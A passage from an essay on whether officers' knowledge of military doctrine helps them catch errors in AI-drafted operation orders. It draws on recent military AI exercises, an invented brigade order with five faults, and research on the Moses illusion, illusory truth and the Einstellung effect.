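Several more exercises have taken place since, and their published results cover speed, workload and how well tools and services work together. EIN Presswire's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* gives the official account of MASH, a two-week experiment that combined tools from the first three DASH events. Space Force personnel took part for the first time, and four allied nations observed. In a release, Henley (2026) reports another DASH in September, in which a Space Force officer led a crew. Researchers there collected data on workload, according to ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, but the published findings don't include a count of the errors that operators caught or missed.

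The Army Research Laboratory took its planning tool, COA-GPT, to a large experiment in California in July 2026 and published no error figures. In October, according to Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*, the Army announced that its III Armored Corps had tested AI tools in a planning exercise with British and Polish partners. The article calls for "fault-injection trials", in which organisers deliberately introduce errors, because an invented event could lose its exercise label and enter a real operation. Organisers could also use these trials to test whether officers notice a wrong march time.

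Other staffs have described their checks on AI output but have not measured them. More than 70 leaders attended a US Space Command planning summit in November 2025, where staff members verified the AI's outputs. *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning* (Oxford, 2026) quotes an analyst who called the process "AI generated, human curated". Also in November 2025, the Army's Command and General Staff College held a wargame. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), AI increased output in the wargame and led novice planners to apply doctrine more deeply. Without a test of the novices working alone, it is hard to know how much of that doctrine they understood and how much the tool supplied.

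Scale AI, which sells these systems and argues for wider use of AI in wargames, concedes that current experiments are "weakly instrumented" and yield too little comparative evidence.

### Who found the errors

The case for expertise is strongest when one looks at who noticed each fault.

| Exercise | Fault | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Brigade training rotation | Wrong units, inverted phase lines, invented control measures, wrong march times | Section chiefs, while checking the drafts |
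| War College wargame | Plan ignored limits on resources | Players, thirty minutes into the game |
| War College strategists' exercise | No mention of Taiwan | The lead facilitator |
| DASH 2 | Infrared weapon chosen despite cloud | Not stated |

Noticing most of these faults required subject knowledge. A clerk with a list of unit names would be unlikely to notice that a regional plan exceeded the available resources or that a policy towards China ignored Taiwan. The brigade produced three orders during its rotation, and the captains report no mishap that they traced to an AI error, though a serious undetected fault could easily have caused one. It is therefore reasonable to believe that these officers' training helped and that people without it would have missed more.

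But every fault in the table is there because somebody noticed it. A detection rate requires counts of both the errors caught and the errors missed, and here only those caught are on record. The lawyers' invented citations leave the opposite gap. A march time that is wrong by half an hour may cause no visible mishap, or one that everybody blames on traffic. The brigade is the only case where it is clear that the people responsible for the draft caught the errors before anyone used it.

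The participants also knew they were trying out a new tool. The captains' section chiefs refused to treat AI output as validated, and the Marine students knew that language models hallucinate. Officers who have used the same tool every day for a year may check less, as people who monitor reliable automation tend to do. But officers may also check an order more carefully when real lives depend on it. Exercises with volunteers and new software can't show which effect is larger.

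A headquarters could estimate its misses without planting any errors, by having two officers check the same draft separately. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake:

$$\text{estimated total} = \frac{\text{errors found by A} \times \text{errors found by B}}{\text{errors found by both}}$$

Comparing two officers' lists of errors gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. If one officer finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists, then the second officer found half of the first officer's errors. The second officer's 10 are therefore probably about half of the total, which would be 20. Together the two found 16, leaving about four. This estimate is probably too low, because it assumes that all errors are equally easy to find, and both officers will tend to miss the subtle ones. Planting errors avoids that problem, since the organisers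 know how many there are and can record whether a captain or a colonel finds each one.

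## How knowledge of doctrine could help or hinder the detection of errors

The section chiefs who corrected their brigade's AI drafts knew the plan and the ground as well as the doctrine, so their success doesn't show which kind of knowledge mattered. Doctrine should be considered separately because officers are likely to know it and language models are likely to be able to reproduce it. A model trained on the manuals can put "fix", "seize" and "envelop" in the right places, as Hermes gave the Marine students good answers about doctrine. Knowing those terms may help an officer catch a draft's errors, or may only help the officer confirm that it sounds like an order.

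The experiments in this section tested chess players, graduate students and members of the public, so applying their results to officers and doctrine is an inference.

### A brigade order with five faults

The following extract from a machine-drafted brigade order is invented. To fix an enemy is to hold it in place, and to envelop it is to go around it and attack from the side or rear.

> 1st Battalion fixes the enemy on Hill 212 from the west. 3rd Battalion envelops through the northern meadows and seizes the hill from the rear. 2nd Battalion, with one company, clears the enemy in Arnau, holding them inside the town while the brigade passes. 3rd Battalion departs at 0200 and moves 36 km on Route BLUE at 24 km/h. Its lead vehicle reaches the attack position at 0300. All vehicles cross the Lenz bridge (load class 80). Tactical tasks are as defined in FM 3-90-1.

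| In the draft | In fact | What knowing doctrine does |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd Battalion "clears" the enemy | The task described is to contain them | Reveals the fault |
| Terms come from FM 3-90-1 | The Army has replaced that manual | Reveals the fault only if the officer's knowledge is current |
| Lenz bridge is class 80 | It is class 40 | Is silent, and the correct form may reassure |
| Lead vehicle arrives at 0300 | It arrives at 0330 | Adds little to simple arithmetic |
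| 3rd Battalion envelops from the north | The meadows are a marsh | May make the plan look right |

Knowledge of doctrine helps most directly with the word "clears." *FM 3-90-1* (2013), a US Army tactics manual, lists both "clear" and "contain" as tactical tasks and notes that an attacking unit needs more combat power to clear an enemy from an area than to contain it there. The draft tells one company to hold the enemy inside the town, which fits "contain." An officer who knows both terms can see that "clears" contradicts the rest of the sentence, whereas a civilian might read it as a general word for dealing with the enemy. A company commander who took the verb literally could end up fighting through a defended town.

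The reference to FM 3-90-1 is out of date, because the U.S. Army's *Tactics* (FM 3-90) superseded it in May 2023. The error may be harmless where the new manual kept the old definition, but where a definition has changed, a brigade and its battalions could read the same verb and prepare for different tasks. An officer who follows changes in doctrine would notice the old number, while one who learned the 2013 manual thoroughly and never opened its replacement might find the reference reassuring.

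Language models could easily repeat outdated doctrine, because old manuals remain online beside new ones. The Federation of American Scientists posts many Army manuals with a warning that some may not be the latest versions. Officers also need time to learn new doctrine. When the U.S. Army released a new operations manual in 2022, it planned to send mobile training teams to introduce it to leaders. An officer can check the meaning of a term in the U.S. Army's *FM 1-02.1*, which compiles the terms approved for its doctrine. This takes a minute and very little experience, but someone first has to suspect that the definition is old.

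A bridge's load class indicates how heavy a vehicle it can carry. Suppose the brigade's tanks need a bridge of at least class 70. An officer can learn from doctrine that the order should give the class of any bridge on the route, so a trained reader might well have noticed if the draft had left it out. But the model has put a false figure in the right place, and it is high enough for the tanks, so the reader has no omission to notice. Only an engineer's report or knowledge of that particular bridge would reveal the error.

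Anyone can check the march time:

$$\text{time} = \frac{36 \text{ km}}{24 \text{ km/h}} = 1.5 \text{ hours}$$

The lead vehicle therefore arrives at 0330. Training in road movement does prompt officers to ask a useful question about when the last vehicle arrives. If the battalion has 100 vehicles and each takes up 60 metres of road, the column is 6 km long and needs another 15 minutes to close up. The whole battalion has arrived by 0345, three-quarters of an hour after the time the draft gives for the lead vehicle. But an officer who knows to ask about the last vehicle can still accept the draft's wrong arrival time for the lead vehicle.

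Knowledge of doctrine could do the most harm when officers check the envelopment. An envelopment, in which one force holds the enemy from the front while another goes round the side, is a standard way to attack a defended hill, and the draft describes it correctly. But on the map, the northern meadows are a marsh with one farm track, which a tank battalion could not use. The Army's 2001 edition of *FM 3-90* says that its tactics "require judgment in application". An officer who followed that advice would compare the plan with the map, but one who checked only whether the draft matched doctrine would find nothing wrong.

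### Patterns that experts recognise

Research on firefighters gives a reason to expect experienced officers to do better than this. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues studied how fire company commanders make decisions when they have no time to compare options. The researchers expected the commanders to weigh two options, but the commanders usually thought of only one.

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe how fire commanders make decisions through a process Klein calls recognition-primed decision making. A commander recognises a familiar kind of situation, and a plausible action comes to mind. The commander imagines carrying it out in the current fire and goes ahead if it would work. If it has a weakness, the commander modifies it, or turns to the next most plausible action if no easy change will fix it.

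People who recognize a situation also expect it to develop in a certain way. A fire commander who knows how flames usually spread through a building can notice when they behave differently, or see signs that a house is about to collapse. Similarly, an officer who has seen companies fight in towns may find the word "clears" odd before working out why.

Klein's model draws on research on chess. Chase and Simon estimated in 1973 that a master can immediately recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces, which take about a decade of serious play to acquire. These patterns help a master find a good move without calculating every possibility. If officers build up similar patterns from exercises and operations, they could notice faults in AI advice that a novice would find only by checking every line.

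Experts sometimes notice things that no textbook mentions. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but could not at first explain how. When researchers asked the nurses about specific cases, they identified a range of cues, some of which were not in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so general rules about adults could have misled a nurse. Likewise, an officer may know from a previous exercise that a dry-looking meadow won't carry tanks, even though no manual mentions that meadow.

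This research shows what skilled recognition can do but provides much less evidence of how often it fails. Researchers in this field usually choose experts by their reputation among colleagues and their history of success, and seldom by a measured error rate. A fire captain who regularly missed signs of danger would therefore be less likely to be included.

Another difference is that a fire commander looks at the building, while an officer reading a draft order looks mainly at words about the ground. Years of reading orders have taught the officer what an order should look like, and the machine's draft fits that pattern very well. The envelopment looks wrong only when the officer imagines the tanks moving through the meadows. In Klein's model, this is the step where the commander mentally tries out the action, and an officer in a hurry can skip it because the draft has already supplied a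 plausible plan.

### Knowing the answer and missing the error

People often miss an error even when they know the fact it contradicts. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion.

*Moses, money, and multiple-choice* summarises the original experiments by Erickson and Mattson. They warned participants that some questions might be distorted, then asked four distorted questions. Participants answered as if nothing were wrong 52.3% of the time, despite having the relevant knowledge. When the researchers moved the wrong name to the start of a sentence and asked whether the sentence was true or false, the rate fell to 26.5%. When they replaced Noah with Nixon, the illusion disappeared.

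People asked how many animals Moses took on the ark often miss the error because Moses resembles Noah, but they notice it if the name is Nixon. "Clear" and "contain" are similarly close, since a unit might receive either task against an enemy in a town. Any officer would notice a draft that told 2nd Battalion to "bake" the enemy. Language models rarely make mistakes of that kind, so most of the errors left for an officer to find are probably plausible substitutions, such as "clear" for "contain".

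Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, tested whether specialists are better at noticing errors in questions about their own field. Graduate students in biology and history answered questions from both subjects while watching for mistakes. One question asked in which US state the forty-niners were searching for oil, when they were searching for gold. The students were less likely to miss errors in their own field or to repeat them later.

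This is fairly direct evidence that subject knowledge helps. Each group was expert in one subject and relatively inexperienced in the other, so a difference in general intelligence or care between them could not easily explain the result. The result suggests that an officer who has studied tactical tasks would be more likely to notice "clears" than an equally careful officer from another branch who has not. A fuel specialist should have the same advantage with a fuel estimate.

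But the specialists still missed some errors in their own fields, even when Cantor and Marsh bolded and underlined them. The students were unlikely to have skipped over the marked words. Cantor and Marsh suggest that people often judge truth by a shortcut instead of retrieving what they know, because the shortcut is usually right. If so, highlighting every tactical task in a draft may not be enough. Asking the officer to write down the task each unit should have, and then compare it with the verb in the draft, might work better because the officer would have to use the relevant knowledge.

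The frequency of errors also seems to matter. In *Memory and the Moses illusion*, participants missed many distorted questions but were better at catching them when they were more common. This fits the research on reliable automation, so an officer who finds all five faults in the invented order might miss the wrong march time if it were the only fault.

Readers can also remember an error they overlooked and use it later, as participants in the Moses experiments sometimes did. An officer who reads past "load class 80" could repeat the figure when discussing the next operation, and colleagues would then hear it from a trusted person instead of a machine.

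### Repeated statements and familiar phrases

Repetition can also make a false statement seem truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, people rate how interesting some statements are, then judge whether those statements and some new ones are true. They tend to accept the repeated statements more often. The usual explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to process.

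Repeating a statement can make it seem truer, and many researchers assumed that this happened only when people didn't know the answer. Fazio and colleagues tested the assumption in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015) by including statements about facts the participants knew. Repetition made those statements seem truer too, so knowing the right answer did not fully protect people.

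The researchers also compared two explanations of how people reach a judgement. In one, people search their memory first and rely on fluency only if they find nothing. In the other, a fluent statement can be accepted before any search takes place. For a false statement, the two explanations give these chances of a wrong "true" response:

$$\text{knowledge first: } (1-K)\,[F + (1-F)G]$$

$$\text{fluency first: } F + (1-F)(1-K)G$$

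*K* is the chance that the person retrieves the right knowledge, *F* is the chance that fluency decides the answer when it has the opportunity, and *G* is the chance of guessing "true". Suppose that for one officer *K* is 90%, *F* is 30% and *G* is 50%. The officer would accept 6.5% of false statements if knowledge came first and 33.5% if fluency did. More study would greatly reduce the error rate in the first case, but in the second the officer would still accept at least 30% of false statements however much doctrine they learned.

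Fazio and colleagues found that the fluency-first model fitted their data better than the knowledge-first model. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, which appeared online in December 2025, disputes that conclusion. It argues that the original knowledge-first model was badly specified, and reports that a corrected version explained seven earlier data sets about as well as the fluency-first model did.

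To distinguish between the models, they then had 198 people judge true statements, plausible falsehoods and implausible falsehoods. The participants had seen half of the statements before. The effect of repetition was 0.37 standard deviations for true statements, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for implausible falsehoods. Clear knowledge therefore weakened the effect but did not remove it. The knowledge-first model fitted these results well and the fluency-first model poorly.

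In a second experiment with 126 students, a helpful hint before each statement made the students much better at telling true from false, but did not significantly change the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fitted better, though this time neither model fitted well. The two experiments in *Rethinking Knowledge’s Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) make it hard to argue that fluency simply overrides knowledge. They support giving officers the engineer's report beside the sentence about the bridge, since relevant information at the moment of judgement helped far more than repetition hurt.

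These experiments repeated whole claims, so they don't show that a familiar doctrinal phrase makes a new claim more believable. An officer has read "fixes the enemy" hundreds of times, but has never before read that this battalion should envelop through these meadows. The results apply more directly when a model copies a false figure into several parts of an order. If "load class 80" appears in the main text, the movement annex and the engineer annex, an officer may count one mistake as three separate sources.

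Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020) report in *An initial accuracy focus prevents illusory truth* that focusing on accuracy when first reading a claim prevents repetition from making it seem truer. Officers often skim a long draft for its general idea before they check it. This evidence suggests they might do better to check the facts during the first reading.

### A familiar solution that hides a better one

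An officer who recognises a standard scheme, such as the draft's envelopment, may stop looking for another. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set. In *Inflexibility of experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) measured it in chess players, whose skill is rated unusually precisely.

Researchers showed 34 strong chess players a position that could be won in two ways. A famous sequence called the "smothered mate" took five moves, and a less familiar one took three. The researchers asked them to find the shortest win and set no time limit. Players who missed it then saw a nearly identical position, with one piece moved so that the smothered mate was impossible. A separate group of 24 weaker players saw only this second position.

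| Players | Number | Found the shorter win beside the familiar one | Found it when the familiar one was impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 6 | 100% | Not tested |
| International masters | 6 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 11 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 11 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 8 | Not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 8 | Not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 8 | Not tested | 0% |

The candidate masters all had the skill to find the shorter win, but none found it while the familiar one was available. Greater skill helped a great deal, with each additional 100 rating points multiplying the odds of success by about 3.7. All six grandmasters succeeded, but the groups were small, and this result may overstate how reliably grandmasters find the shorter win. The researchers' statistical model puts an average grandmaster's chance of success at 64%.

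Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the familiar solution reduced experts to the level of players about three standard deviations weaker. The comparison is reasonable for the international masters, who did about as well as Class A players did when the familiar solution was absent. It is much less informative for the candidate masters, whom the researchers matched with Class C players because both groups scored zero. Neither group could have scored lower, so nobody can tell how far the candidate masters' performance fell.

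All the players noticed the smothered mate first and then searched for a shorter win, but those who failed to find one gave up after about eight or nine seconds. In a later experiment, the same researchers tracked the eyes of candidate masters (*The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, 2010). The players said they were looking for another solution, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the familiar one. A staff officer who sincerely reports considering alternatives to the envelopment might likewise have spent that time looking at the same hill and northern route.

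The familiar idea still interfered after the researchers removed it. Players who started with the second position solved it in 37 seconds, while those who had already seen the position with the smothered mate took 78 seconds. If officers respond the same way, rejecting the machine's scheme would not completely free them from its influence.

The researchers also showed both solutions to 12 other expert players, who predicted that 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter one, although none had. A commander who sees a fault after someone points it out may similarly overestimate how many of the staff would have found it.

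In the chess problem, the familiar smothered mate worked, so a player who chose it still won, whereas the envelopment through the marsh in the invented order would fail. When the smothered mate was impossible, every strong player who saw that position found the other win. This suggests that experts can abandon a standard solution when they see that it doesn't work. The greater danger may come from a plan that would work but lose more lives or take more time than another, because nothing forces the officer to look for a better one.

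Chess players also have the whole position in front of them, while an officer reading only the draft does not. The marsh is on the map but not in the draft, so an officer who never checks the map cannot see that the scheme fails.

Established knowledge may be harder to give up when the rules change. Bilalić and colleagues cite an experiment by Frensch and Sternberg in which people played bridge under altered rules. Experts still played better than novices, but they had more trouble adapting to deep changes. Bilalić and colleagues object that the players were experts in ordinary bridge, not in the altered game. That objection is less reassuring for doctrine, because a new manual can change a definition while officers continue in the same jobs. An officer who knew the 2013 manual by heart might need more practice with a new definition than someone learning it for the first time.

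Researchers could use the invented order to test the effect of doctrine by giving some officers the standard envelopment and others an unfamiliar scheme that fails because of the same marsh. If familiar doctrine hides the problem, officers who know it well should miss the marsh more often in the first version than in the second. A version with dry northern meadows would show whether officers were recognising the fault or just rejecting machine-written plans.

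### Which judgements officers can learn to trust

Klein admired expert intuition, while Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting its mistakes. They expected to disagree when they wrote together, but they concluded that intuition is reliable only when the environment is predictable enough for experience to be useful and the person has the opportunity to learn its regularities. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a broad consensus that expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

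Road movement meets both conditions fairly well. Vehicles take about the same time on similar roads, and the planner can find out the same day when the column arrived. Officers who plan artillery and other fires also get prompt feedback when an observer reports where the rounds landed. A logistics officer can compare a fuel estimate with what the battalion used. Officers who do these jobs often and see the results have a good chance of developing reliable intuition. On this reasoning, a transport officer's feeling that 0300 is too early deserves attention even before the officer calculates the time.

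Learning to judge enemy intent is much harder, because an enemy can change plans or deceive, and a staff may never find out what the enemy originally meant to do. If an enemy reserve stays put, the estimate that it would not move may have been right, or the enemy may have changed its mind. Exercises can help because the opposing commander can explain the plan afterwards. But an officer who has planned against the same training force ten times may mainly have learned how that force behaves.

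Officers get even less feedback on their judgements about escalation, because few have been involved in a crisis between major powers. An officer judging whether a strike would provoke retaliation may know a lot about the subject but have almost no record of being right or wrong on similar questions. Long service makes the officer's judgement sound more authoritative, but it provides little of the practice that would make it more accurate.

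Confidence is a poor guide to which of these judgements to trust. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israel Defense Forces, and felt strongly that he knew each candidate and could predict how well they would do. Statistics from the officer training school showed that his unit's assessments had negligible predictive value, but this feedback did not weaken his conviction about the next candidate. A colonel could likewise feel certain about the enemy's next move without being any more likely to be right.

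Even in predictable tasks, experts do not always use the rules they know. Tversky and Kahneman asked trained statisticians and researchers to choose sample sizes for realistic studies. When the participants followed their intuition, they made mistakes that their training should have prevented, so Tversky and Kahneman recommended calculation instead. For the invented order, this means computing every march time and looking up every bridge, even if the reader is an experienced officer who feels sure that 36 km takes an hour.

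Routine calculation would also make the checks more consistent. Kahneman and Klein cite a study in which 29 clinicians used personality test scores to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. A simple statistical model of each clinician's judgements was almost always more accurate than the clinician, because the model applied the same weights every time. Officers checking drafts are likely to be inconsistent too, accepting a figure late at night that they would have questioned in the morning.

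No such rule determines whether to envelop from the north or attack from the south. The marsh rules out one version of the plan, but the choice among the others depends on how the enemy will respond. An experienced officer may still be the best person to make that choice, but the fact that a draft follows doctrine adds little evidence that its choice is right.
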